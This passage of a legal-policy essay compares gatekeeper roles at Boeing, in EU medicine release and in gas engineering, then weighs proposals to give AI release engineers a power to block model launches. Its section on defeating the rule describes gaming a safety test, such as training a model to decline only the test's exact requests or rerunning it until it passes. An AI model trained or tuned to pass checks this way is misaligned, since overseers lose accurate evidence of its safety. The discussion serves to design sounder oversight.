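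Other Boeing employees could only complain. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, told the head of the 737 programme that tired workers and late parts were endangering quality. When they met, he recommended temporarily stopping the production line, but Boeing increased production. After the first crash Pierson wrote to the chief executive, the company's lawyers and every member of the board, and the board never replied. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash. But his case shows how little an employee can achieve by raising concerns internally when the company does not need that employee's approval. The delegated inspectors could have withheld certificates from individual aircraft that did not meet requirements, though none of them had the power to slow the factory down.

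### A ban on pressure and what followed

In December 2020 Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners to interfere with delegated employees. A supervisor who does so is personally liable for a civil penalty under 49 U.S.C. 44742, which FindLaw reproduces. The delegated employee must promptly report interference to a designated office within the company. That office must investigate and send the FAA both the report and the results of the investigation. The same Act extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

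The statute defines interference as "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to influence the employee improperly. The definition also includes other duties that conflict with the employee's work for the FAA. It clearly covers a manager who shouts at an inspector until she signs, but probably not one who says nothing and later gives her a smaller pay rise.

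The ban also leaves out companies that make only parts of an aircraft, because the statute applies only to companies that manufacture large airliners. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a GE Aviation employee had to prepare engines for conformity tests and also run those tests on the FAA's behalf. Those duties plainly conflict, but the ban does not cover GE, which makes engines.

The expert panel began work in March 2023, a little over two years after the ban. It conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. By then Boeing had moved the management of the delegated unit away from the design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to advise its members. The panel told the FAA that the reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still affect delegated employees through their salaries and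 the rankings that decide whom to furlough first. Some employees said their managers had begun to treat them differently or had made changes to their assignments that the employees had not requested.

After the reorganisation, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A delegated engineer's ordinary supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its reforms were working but received none, so it could not judge their effect. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made a few of them more guarded. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

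Enforcement cases provide firmer evidence. In an earlier case, the FAA alleged that Boeing managers outside the delegated unit had put undue pressure on its members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. It also alleged that employees in two units had reported to managers the FAA had not approved for that role. Those events came before the ban. On 12 September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the ban was in force. During that period, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a delegated employee to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the delegated employee had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards.

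Boeing paid the full US$3.1 million fine in January 2026, but nobody announced the payment until September, when the FAA and Boeing confirmed it to Reuters (BNN Bloomberg, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had led a Senate investigation of the company, called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business".

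He has a point. The sum was the most the law allowed, but it also covered hundreds of failures in Boeing's quality system and the presentation of two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Even divided among only 200 violations, it comes to less than $16,000 each. If pressing an inspector saved the company $100,000 by avoiding a late delivery, the pressure would still be profitable after a fine of that size, even if the FAA caught every instance. The FAA did not announce a separate amount for the pressure or any penalty for the employee who applied it. The ban would have applied to that person only if he or she was a supervisor.

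It is also unclear whether the delegated employee signed. If she refused, her power to withhold approval worked despite the pressure. If she gave in, it failed, although the FAA still learned of the pressure through a report or some other way. In either case, the ban had not stopped colleagues from pressuring her.

The FAA had a stronger sanction than the $3.1 million fine. Mathrubhumi's *FAA slaps Boeing with $3.1M fine over safety lapses* reports that in September 2025 FAA inspectors were checking each 737 MAX and 787 before certifying it, rather than leaving much of that work to Boeing. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency also capped production at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. Such a cap can cost a manufacturer far more than $3 million. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports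 that on 17 July 2026 the FAA announced it was returning to Boeing the authority to certify both models. Boeing's delegated inspectors can therefore block deliveries again, which gives Boeing a renewed reason to influence them.

### The Qualified Person who certifies medicines

Article 48 of Directive 2001/83/EC requires a medicine manufacturer in the European Union to have at least one Qualified Person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. Article 49 sets the qualifications, normally a university degree in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a related subject and at least two years of practical experience in an authorised manufacturer. Article 50 let people who were already doing the job when the rules were introduced continue under certain conditions. Under Article 51, the company may not release a batch for sale until the Qualified Person has certified in a register that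 the batch meets the legal requirements. The company must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years.

Suppose a factory makes a batch of 200,000 blood-pressure tablets. The company holds the batch in quarantine while its laboratory tests samples against the specifications in the marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the medicine. Production staff record anything that went wrong, such as a drying oven that ran too hot for ten minutes. The Qualified Person reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify the batch, which stays in quarantine unless she does.

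Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, in its current version since 2016, sets out how much discretion the qualified person has when deciding whether to certify a batch. If the tablets fail a registered specification, for example because they contain too little of the active ingredient, she may not certify them, so she has an objective ground for refusing. If they meet every specification but something unexpected happened during production, she has to rely on her own judgment, and may certify them once the company has investigated the event and she has assessed its effect on quality.

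The annex lists about twenty matters that she must ensure, including the source of the ingredients and the state of the equipment. Because she cannot check everything herself, she may rely on trained colleagues and on audits of other sites. She has to know that the system producing the evidence is reliable, much as Jack Gillum had to know that someone had checked the Hyatt Regency drawings before he sealed them.

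Article 52 requires member states to make sure that Qualified Persons do their duty, either through administrative measures or through a professional code of conduct. States may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. The directive leaves the details to national law, so they vary. In Britain, which kept the system after leaving the EU, the medicines regulator can order a company to stop using a Qualified Person who is failing in the role. She would lose that job and have difficulty finding a similar one, which is a more serious threat than most fines.

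The EU's medicines directive does not protect a Qualified Person from being dismissed for refusing approval. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of medicines law, but it helps her only if she also reports the breach. Otherwise she would have to rely on ordinary employment law, where she could argue that the company dismissed her for obeying the law.

French law goes further by requiring a pharmaceutical company to have a "responsible pharmacist", who must hold a position in top management and normally also acts as the company's Qualified Person, with the power to block a release. If the company's other managers disagree with this pharmacist about applying a rule that protects public health, the pharmacist must inform the national medicines agency. The pharmacist still depends on the company for a living, but a manager who wants to overrule the pharmacist quietly has to expect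 the agency to get in touch.

The contamination of valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine, shows what a Qualified Person can miss. In 2012 a Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai, changed how it made the active ingredient, and the new process produced traces of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. Nobody discovered this until 2018, when European authorities recalled many of the affected medicines. Every batch sold in the EU in those years needed a Qualified Person's certificate. The batches had passed the required tests, which did not cover NDMA because nobody expected it to be there. More courage or a heavier penalty would not have helped, because the Qualified Persons had no failed result on which to refuse. Most of them also worked for companies that had bought the ingredient from someone else.

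There is much less evidence on how Qualified Persons behave under pressure than there is for Boeing. There is no well-known equivalent of the 2016 survey or the 2024 panel, and no prominent disciplinary case centered on a refusal. This could mean that employers rarely press Qualified Persons, or that those who are pressed settle the matter privately or give way. EU manufacturing rules require companies to conduct a yearly review of batches that failed their specifications, and inspectors can read those reviews. But a batch may fail in the laboratory before anyone asks the Qualified Person to certify it, so even a full count of failed batches would not show how often a Qualified Person's refusal stopped a batch from being released.

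### The engineer's seal on gas work

Most engineers employed by American companies never need a licence or a seal, because most states have some form of industrial exemption, which lets an exempt company's own employees design its products or facilities without a licensed engineer's approval. The exemption is usually justified on the grounds that the company is liable for their work and so has good reason to supervise it. It therefore relies on company liability, and gatekeeping is supposed to supplement that liability where it fails.

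Until the end of 2018, Massachusetts exempted the engineering work of public utilities. On 13 September that year, a crew working for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing cast-iron gas mains in Lawrence with plastic pipe. Regulators, the devices that control gas pressure, adjusted the flow of gas using readings from sensors on the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell, so the regulators opened further and sent gas at far too high a pressure into homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed 18-year-old Leonel Rondon, and sent more than 20 people to hospital.

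The crew had followed the company's plans, which did not tell it to move the sensing lines to the new main first. Some people at Columbia Gas understood the danger, and prosecutors later said the company had known since at least 2015 that mishandling these lines could cause a catastrophe. But the people who looked after the pressure regulators did not have to review every construction plan, so what they knew was not used in this one.

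The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, issued urgent recommendations two months after the explosions. It reasoned that a review by every relevant department and a professional engineer's seal would probably have revealed the omission. It asked Massachusetts to end the exemption for utilities and require the seal on their engineering drawings. It also asked Columbia's parent company, NiSource, to have all the relevant departments review its plans and to obtain a seal before starting work.

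A licensed engineer who looked only at the pipe drawings could have sealed them without noticing the fault, which lay in how the new pipe would interact with equipment elsewhere. The departments could have supplied the missing knowledge, and having to seal the drawings would have given one person a strong reason to ask for it. However, the Board was judging a single accident with hindsight, and nobody can be certain what a different engineer would have seen.

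The Massachusetts law, signed on 31 December 2018, requires a professional engineer to approve gas engineering work that could pose a material risk to public safety, and lets the state's utility regulator decide which work that is. The engineer checks the plan before anyone builds anything, so she can withhold approval earlier than employees in the other industries can. An engineer who carelessly seals a dangerous plan can lose her licence, and injured people may try to sue her, though in practice the company usually pays.

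State licensing law gives little protection to an engineer who refuses to seal a plan her employer wants sealed. A federal pipeline statute, 49 U.S.C. 60129, protects her better, but like the rule for nuclear workers, it helps only if she can name the law that the plan would break. It may not help her if she refuses to seal an incomplete drawing, which can be bad engineering without clearly violating any law.

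In its final report in 2019, the Board asked 31 other states to remove similar exemptions, and their response was uneven. Congress took a softer approach in December 2020, in a law partly named after Rondon. The law required gas distribution companies to have qualified people review and certify their construction plans, but the reviewer could be a professional engineer, a subject matter expert or another employee with the right knowledge. A company can therefore comply by using an unlicensed employee, who has no professional standing to lose. The review may still catch mistakes, since most of its value comes from having knowledgeable people read the plans, but an unlicensed reviewer has much less independence if a manager disagrees with her.

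No executive or engineer went to prison for the explosions. Columbia Gas pleaded guilty in 2020 to violating federal pipeline safety law and paid a fine of about $53 million, and NiSource sold the business. No good study has examined whether gas work has become safer where the law requires an engineer's seal. Disasters on this scale are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence of improvement.

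### How the three compare

| | Boeing's delegated employees | Qualified Person | Professional engineer on gas work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step that has to wait | Approving a design or certifying a finished aircraft | Releasing a batch of medicine for sale | Starting gas work that could endanger the public |
| Standard | FAA regulations and the approved design | Marketing authorisation and manufacturing rules | Engineering standards and pipeline regulations |
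| Personal liability | Loss of delegated authority; prosecution for knowing falsehoods | Suspension or removal from the role; other penalties vary by country | Loss of licence; lawsuits for negligence |
| Protection from pressure | Ban on interference by supervisors; whistleblower protection | Mostly ordinary employment law; in France, a management position and a duty to inform the regulator | Federal protection for refusing unlawful pipeline practices |
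| Dependence on the employer | High: pay and furlough rankings | High for staff, lower for contractors with several clients | High for staff, lower for outside engineers |
| Replaceability | Colleagues in the unit may be able to sign; the FAA must approve new members | Another Qualified Person may be able to certify | Another engineer can take over, but must take responsibility for the work |
| View of the whole | Often one part of a design, or one aircraft | The records of a whole batch, but only the dangers that someone tests for | Limited unless other departments contribute |
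| Evidence on performance | A survey, an expert panel and enforcement cases | Very little that is public | One accident without a seal; no good before-and-after study |

None of these laws removes dependence on the employer. A licence or recognised qualification helps because it remains useful after a dismissal. A Qualified Person who leaves one manufacturer can work for another, and some work as contractors for several companies at once, which makes them more like auditors. A Boeing engineer cannot use her delegated authority outside Boeing unless another manufacturer hires her into a similar role. This may partly explain why the panel heard so much about pay and furlough rankings.

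The laws deal better with the risk that a company will replace an employee who refuses, because it cannot give the task to anyone it likes. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member that a maker of large airliners wants to add to its delegated unit, so Boeing cannot quickly appoint a more compliant inspector. The panel also heard that experienced members were leaving faster than Boeing could replace them. That gives those who remain more power to refuse, but also more work, and workload was one of the pressures people named in 2016.

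The remaining weakness is that if a medicine company has two Qualified Persons and one refuses a batch, the directive does not forbid the company to ask the other. A simple rule could fix most of this. The first person would record the refusal and the reasons, and anyone who later approved the same item would have to read and answer them, so the second person could not claim ignorance of the problem. Licensing rules for engineers provide a related safeguard by generally forbidding engineers to seal work they did not prepare or supervise. A utility therefore cannot get a quick signature from an uninvolved engineer without asking that engineer to break the rules.

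Of the three problems, limited view is the hardest to solve by requiring someone's approval. The people who approved batches of contaminated valsartan had all the required test results. Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew important facts about MCAS that the FAA did not receive. In Lawrence, other staff knew about the sensing lines. A power to block worked poorly, or would have, wherever the person holding it lacked information that others had.

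Written standards helped most. They let an employee refuse without defending a personal opinion about risk, and they let an outsider check whether she was right. A Qualified Person does not have to persuade her managers that an underdosed tablet is dangerous, because the regulator settled the acceptable dose when it licensed the medicine. Incomplete standards also work against her, because a manager can point out that the product passed every required test and ask why she still objects.

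A finished item is also easier to judge than a plan. An aircraft on the delivery ramp or a sealed batch of tablets will not change much between inspection and sale, so the employee can say exactly what she approved. The effects of a gas plan depend on the pipes already in the ground and on how the crew carries out the work.

A company finds it harder to ignore an employee's refusal when a regulator backs her authority to sign, as Boeing found when the FAA took over the inspection of its aircraft. But the regulator can also undermine the employee. FAA staff told the expert panel about cases in which agency managers had agreed with Boeing to overrule both a delegated employee and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. An employee who angers her managers by refusing, and then sees the regulator side with them, will probably be more reluctant to refuse again. The panel also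 found that FAA staff asked delegated employees for information beyond their official tasks. This may be useful to the agency, but it makes an employee with a narrow power to refuse an informal informant as well, and colleagues may then tell her less.

### Why refusals are hard to count

When one of these employees stops something dangerous, there is usually no accident and often no public record, whereas failures lead to crashes, recalls and court cases. A history based on records of failures will therefore make the system look worse than it is. Relying on the companies' assurances instead will create the opposite bias.

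Counting the dangerous items that get through does not solve the problem. If N non-compliant aircraft reach the inspectors and they refuse a share r of them, the number that escape is:

N × (1 − r)

Suppose inspectors at one factory receive 10 non-compliant aircraft and refuse 80 percent, while inspectors at another receive 100 and refuse 98 percent. Two bad aircraft leave each factory, so from outside the inspectors look equally good, even though those at the first factory stopped 8 and those at the second stopped 98.

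The number of refusals can mislead as well. Managers who know that an inspector will refuse a bad aircraft have a reason to fix it before showing it to her. A very effective inspector may therefore refuse almost nothing, and so may a timid one who signs whatever she receives. Boeing presented two unairworthy aircraft to the FAA in the period covered by the 2025 fines, but that figure does not include any others that its own people had already sent back for repair.

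A regulator could learn more by recording refusals and rechecking a random sample of approvals. Suppose employees refuse 40 aircraft and approve 1,000. The regulator reinspects 100 of the approved aircraft and finds one that is non-compliant, which suggests that about ten of the 1,000 are. The employees would then have refused 40 of about 50 non-compliant aircraft, or 80 percent. One finding in a sample of 100 is weak evidence, so the true share could be well above or below that. The method would also miss aircraft that managers repaired because they expected a refusal, and any danger that neither the employees nor the regulator knew to look for.

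## Proposals to give AI engineers a power to block

No AI engineer has legal power comparable to a Qualified Person's power over a batch of medicine. Legal scholars have proposed ways to create such a power or to manage without it. Chinmayi Sharma would make AI engineering a licensed profession whose members could refuse bad orders. Bryan Choi would have courts apply strict liability for now, so whoever built a harmful system would pay for the harm however careful they had been. Rory Van Loo would give ordinary employees confidential routes to regulators. Each proposal can be judged by whether it would help the release engineer, who depends on one employer, has colleagues who can do the same work and knows only part of the system.

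### A licence to practise AI engineering

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes that only licensed engineers should build commercial AI products. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would decide which tasks need a licence, and the board and professional associations would set technical and ethical standards. An engineer who fell below the standards could face a fine, retraining, suspension or the loss of her licence. People harmed by her work could also sue her for malpractice.

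In a malpractice case, the jury uses expert testimony to compare what the professional did with customary practice in the field, instead of deciding for itself what was reasonable. Sharma expects this to protect careful engineers from misguided lawsuits. Licensing has to come before malpractice liability, because American courts have generally refused to recognise malpractice in computing, which has no licensing laws or enforceable code.

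The power to refuse would come from professional standards. Sharma compares the engineer to a doctor whose hospital wants her to see twice as many patients. The hospital cannot demand this if it would make her care substandard. Likewise, if the profession prohibited its members from open-sourcing highly capable models, Meta could not make its engineers do it. The release engineer could tell her manager that a professional standard forbids launching a model that failed its test, and that she could lose her licence for doing so.

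A licence would do the most to stop a manager from simply replacing an engineer who refuses, because the same standard would bind her colleagues. If the manager asked each of the six engineers in turn, each would risk their career by agreeing. But this works only if launching a model requires a licence. Sharma is confident that training a model should count as AI engineering, but she lets the board decide whether compiling data and testing should count too. If the board didn't include launches, the manager could give the launch to unlicensed staff or an AI agent.

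The licence would do less to reduce an engineer's dependence on one employer. Sharma points out that it is portable, so an engineer could take it to a competitor or use it to reassure investors in her own company. But experienced AI engineers can already find other work, and if dismissed they mostly lose unvested shares or a visa. The legal status of the standard may matter more. If it had the force of a federal regulation, California's Labor Code would protect an engineer who refused to break it. If it were only an association's advice, she would be in much the same position as Grace Pierce, who relied on the Hippocratic oath in court and lost.

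Sharma would address the problem of limited knowledge by making the release engineer who gives final approval responsible for everything from the training data to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She bases this on a disciplinary ruling after the Hyatt Regency collapse, in which the American Society of Civil Engineers held the engineer who sealed the design responsible for all of it. The release engineer would then have good reason to question every other team, but could also lose their career over a fault in the training data that they had no practical way of finding.

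Sharma would not require licences in research labs, because researchers there do not build systems for the public. She compares these researchers to doctors who study new treatments but do not treat patients. If the board applied this exemption to a commercial developer's own researchers, licensing would not cover the kind of internal work that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### Employer-paid malpractice insurance

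Sharma expects AI companies to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors. She thinks this would save engineers money and discourage managers from putting them in compromising positions, because the company would share the financial risk. The insurance would also let injured people collect more in damages than an engineer owns.

However, the insurance would remove most of the financial deterrent from the engineer. Suppose a court orders her to pay $20 million for launching a model in breach of the standard, and her employer's policy covers $25 million. The insurer pays the full $20 million and perhaps raises the company's premium by $3 million a year. The higher premium gives the company a reason to behave differently, but the engineer has no more financial reason to refuse than she would without the liability. This has much the same effect as holding the company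 liable, but it requires a trial about one engineer's conduct.

The longer route might still help if insurers demanded better tests or charged more to companies that overruled their engineers. But insurers set premiums largely from past claims, and there are few or none for the rare, very large harms that company liability is worst at deterring. Any damage above the policy's limit would also go unpaid. Sharma herself thinks insurers gained too much influence over medical standards, and she wants the federal government to stop them from pressing AI engineers to compromise for economic reasons.

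Insurance cannot restore an engineer's licence, so the threat of professional discipline would still deter her personally. How much it deterred her would depend on how often the board disciplined engineers. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards enforce their standards too little because they lack staff and money. She suggests funding the AI board generously, making its proceedings more transparent and letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards.

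### Whether the profession has to come first

Sharma says that Choi doubts whether a professional standard suits AI engineers because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. She replies that these are the best reasons to professionalize, since a profession would have to develop the missing standards. Her example is medicine. In the mid-1800s many American doctors had little training, and perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write. A wave of malpractice lawsuits pushed the field toward licences, longer courses and common standards.

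Choi's stated reasons are somewhat different. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, would treat an occupation as a profession if it meets three conditions:

1. Its members have to use subjective judgment, because the field is an inexact art.
2. Those judgments carry a high risk of bad outcomes.
3. The occupation serves a vital function in society.

On this view, disagreement among experts is a reason to use the malpractice standard, because it allows for a range of competent practice when nobody can define one correct method. Choi has two other doubts about applying the standard to AI. In 2024 he thought society did not yet depend on AI services as it does on medicine or ordinary software, so it would lose less if liability discouraged some of them. He also expected experts to agree more easily about deep learning than about conventional software, which would leave less to professional judgment.

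He therefore prefers strict liability for the immediate future. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he wants courts to move to the malpractice standard where experts still disagree, and to ordinary negligence where they agree on a baseline. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also prefers strict liability in the near term.

Sharma's reply to the worry about missing standards is plausible, but a profession can also develop bad customs. Suppose all the leading developers test a model for one week before launch. An engineer who launches after a week has met the custom, even if a month of testing would have found the danger, and a colleague who refuses to launch cannot cite the custom in her defence. The board would have to require a better test, and that written rule would then support her refusal more than the malpractice standard would. *Governing A.I.'s Professional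 Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, reports the related criticism that liability based on custom discourages innovation, because professionals face more legal risk when they depart from the usual method. A safety researcher with a better test could face that problem.

Writing good standards would also take time. Sharma calls the existing AI standards threadbare compared with the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to write, long enough for AI models to change a great deal.

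Courts could apply strict liability sooner because it does not depend on the customs, and they would not have to establish what any particular engineer knew. But it would give the release engineer no power to block. The company would have a reason to listen to her warning, but her manager could still overrule her or ask a colleague instead. Choi complains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that most approaches to AI safety focus on the systems and ignore the people who design, test and maintain them. Strict liability would not necessarily change this inside a company, since executives could respond to the risk without giving those people more authority.

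### Confidential routes for core employees

In *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, Van Loo argues that regulators rely too heavily on staff with law-related jobs, such as lawyers and compliance officers. The number of compliance officers in the United States rose from about 273,000 in 2016 to about 384,000 in 2023. His proposal concerns "core" employees, such as scientists, computer engineers and sales agents. He thinks they could often enforce the law more cheaply and with greater legitimacy, but have to do so from a weak position.

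He suggests that regulators create confidential, easily accessible channels for employees whose companies ignore them. Agencies could do some of this under powers they already have. He also hopes society will come to see private employees as having a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

Van Loo's proposal is mainly about reporting. He wants ethical employees to stay in the company and keep influencing it, and he regards public whistleblowing as perhaps the worst outcome for both the employee and the employer. The release engineer could contact a regulator and keep her job, but the proposal would not make the launch wait for her approval. Even if she never used the channel, executives who knew she had it might take her internal warning more seriously.

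A stronger sense of public duty might lead to more refusals too, but the effect would be limited because an engineer who refuses can be replaced by one who doesn't. Suppose it raised each of the six engineers' chance of refusing from 50 to 70 percent and of reporting from 10 to 20 percent, and that they decided independently. The chance of at least one report would rise by about 27 percentage points, from 47 to 74 percent, while the chance that all six refused would rise by only about 10, from 2 to 12 percent.

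Confidential reporting also makes engineers less dependent on their employer, since a manager cannot easily punish someone without knowing who reported. This protection is weaker in a small team, because if only three people saw a failed test, the manager has few suspects. A regulator could also combine reports from several teams, which helps make up for each engineer's limited knowledge. However, few American officials have clear power to stop a launch.

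Van Loo recognises that the approach has drawbacks, including that companies may become harder to manage when employees push them to do more than the law requires. This problem could be serious in AI, where much dangerous conduct is still legal and worried engineers would therefore often make such demands. He also presents employees as one part of a wider system that still needs well-funded regulators and adequate penalties on companies.

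### A combined rule for the release engineer

The following rule combines a required sign-off with an automatic report and a pause borrowed from British money-laundering law. None of these scholars proposes it.

1. An outside body writes a safety test and sets the passing mark. Developers of the most capable models must run the test on the version they plan to release.
2. The company registers a named release engineer with a regulator. Nobody may open access to the model without her approval, and an AI agent may not give it for her.
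3. If the model fails the test, or there is no result, she must withhold approval. If it passes, she may approve it and faces no penalty for later harm, unless she knew that the result was false.
4. The release system automatically sends her refusal and the test result to the regulator. The launch must wait until the regulator consents or 30 days pass. If the regulator forbids the launch within that time, the company may not proceed.
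5. If the company dismisses, reassigns or replaces her before the review ends, it must report this within one day. The pause continues whoever holds the job.

An engineer who approved a failed model would pay a fine that her employer could not reimburse. The company would pay a much larger fine if it launched a model without an engineer's approval.

In the running case, the model failed its test, so the release engineer must refuse to launch it. She does not have to decide how dangerous the model is, find a recipient for a report or persuade anyone that she is right. Her manager cannot get a colleague to approve the launch instead, because only her approval counts. If the company moves her to another team the next morning, the regulator learns of it that day and can ask her why.

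The rule makes an engineer less dependent on her employer's goodwill, because managers have less reason to blame her for a refusal the law required. The company's records would also show whether she had approved a failed model, so a modest fine could be enough to deter this. But her manager could still give her a poor review a year later. One test result gives her most of the information she needs, though only about the dangers the test covers.

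### How people could defeat it

Executives could choose a compliant engineer before any test, and managers could relabel the launch so that the rule did not seem to apply. The table lists these and other ways to evade the rule.

| Who | How they could defeat the rule | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Register the most compliant engineer before testing starts | Make the company explain every change of engineer in the six months before a launch |
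| Managers | Call the launch a preview, an update or internal use | Apply the rule to any use outside the testing team |
| Testers | Repeat the test and submit only a pass | Log every run automatically |
| The release engineer | Approve a failed model to protect her shares | Make the release system reject an approval without a passing result |
| The company | Launch from another country | Apply the rule to any model offered to domestic users |
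| The regulator | Let the 30 days pass, or consent without looking closely | Publish missed deadlines and the reasons for each consent |

If software can reject an approval without a passing result, the engineer's value would lie mostly in catching irregularities that software cannot easily detect. For example, someone may have tested a safer version than the one about to be released, or changed the scoring the night before. The engineer may notice, and she has a legal duty and a way to contact the regulator.

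The greatest weakness is that the test could be designed so that models pass it. An outside body would probably need the developers' help to write it, because they employ most of the experts. Sharma warns about this dependence in government regulation, but most of the licensed engineers who would help write her standards would work for the same companies. They could choose tasks that current models already fail at, or set the passing mark just below their next model's expected score.

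A company could also weaken a good test. Its engineers might train the model to decline the exact requests in the test but not similar ones, or rerun the test until the model passes. Suppose a dangerous model fails 80 percent of the time and each run is independent. If the company runs the test five times and submits the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. With ten runs, it is about 89 percent. If the law instead treated any failure as final, a safe model that fails 5 percent of the time would have about a 23 percent chance of failing at least once in five runs. It would be better to fix the number of runs and the scoring in advance, and to keep the questions secret until the test begins.

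None of this would help if the test left out the real danger, as the required tests for valsartan did. The release engineer would have a passing result and no grounds to refuse. She would then need a confidential route like Van Loo's to tell the regulator what worried her about the model.

### What the rule would cost

The clearest drawback is delay, because users wait up to 30 days if a safe model fails by mistake. Suppose that delay costs $10 million and releasing a dangerous model would do $2 billion of net harm. If the regulator can tell safe models from dangerous ones by the end of the review, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 10/2,010, or about 0.5 percent. That is far below the 20 percent needed to justify blocking a model permanently in the earlier example.

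Delay could sometimes be dangerous. A company might need to replace a faulty model within hours, and the safer replacement might still fail part of the test. The law would need an emergency exception, but companies would be tempted to describe ordinary launches as emergencies. They should at least have to report each use of the exception and complete the test afterward.

An engineer has less room to refuse defensively under a clear test than under a general duty to prevent harm, but may still withhold approval over a missing page or an ambiguous score. The protection for engineers who approve a model that passed would make this less likely. The regulator could also dismiss trivial refusals within a day or two.

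Naming one engineer also gives prosecutors and executives an easy person to blame. If a model that passed went on to shut down a hospital, the public would know who approved it, but the people who weakened the test might be much harder to identify. In Andrew Siemaszko's case, the engineer was punished but the senior executives above him were not. The law should therefore penalise anyone who falsifies a result or pressures the engineer, and the fine for approving a failed model should not become the main penalty for the launch.

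The rule would also make it harder for small companies to compete. A developer with ten staff would need a registered engineer, someone to cover her holidays and enough money for the test. Licensing could be worse. Sharma reports that nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and that cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She answers that even the harshest critics accept some licences, especially where customers cannot judge the quality of the work. Her reply is fair for powerful models but weaker for an engineer who builds a tool to sort recipes. The combined rule would cost less because it applies only to the most capable models and to one or two people at each company.

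### The case for leaving liability on the company

The company decides whether to train a model, how long to test it, who can launch it and how much to pay the staff. It can stop a launch without relying on the courage of anyone on the release team, combine what every team knows, and pay far more in damages than any engineer could. If it has to bear the full cost of a dangerous release, it has reason to appoint its own gatekeepers where they would be most useful, so lawmakers do not have to guess which engineer should hold the power.

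When executives order a release, the engineer is doing as she is told, which is close to the situation in which Arlen and Kraakman consider strict company liability most plausible. The obvious response is to make such an order expensive for the company. Even if engineers are personally liable, the company may end up paying through higher wages.

Two further arguments favour holding the company liable. First, only strict liability makes a company consider the whole cost to society when it decides how much of an activity to undertake. If it could avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care, it might release too many risky models, documenting its care over each one. Second, companies can often investigate and discipline their own staff more cheaply or accurately than the government can.

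Arlen and Kraakman also answer the worry that strict liability discourages monitoring. They favour a high penalty with a large reduction for companies that monitor and report. Even a company that did everything required would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

Suppose a release does $2 billion of harm, and monitoring raises the probability of detection from 20% to 50%. With a fixed penalty of $10 billion, the company expects to pay $2 billion if it does not monitor and $5 billion if it does, so it is better off not monitoring. Now suppose the penalty is $15 billion without monitoring and $4 billion with it. The company then expects to pay $3 billion if it does not monitor and $2 billion if it does, so it has a reason to monitor even though the law does not threaten any engineer.

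This is a strong argument against making engineers pay, and it deals with dependence, replaceability and limited knowledge better than any other proposal. But it assumes that the company can pay $15 billion and that its executives care whether it does. A company with only $4 billion, or a chief executive who expects to leave before the harm comes to light, may go ahead anyway. Money paid afterward also cannot undo a large number of deaths.

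Those gaps justify a way to stop a launch beforehand more clearly than they justify personal liability for the engineer. Lawmakers could keep the named engineer, the written test and the automatic report, but fine only the company, not the engineer, if a launch went ahead without a valid approval. The engineer would then have less to fear from an honest mistake and less reason to invent an objection. However, her manager could more easily press her into approving a failed model, because she would risk less by agreeing, so the release system and the regulator would have to detect such approvals.
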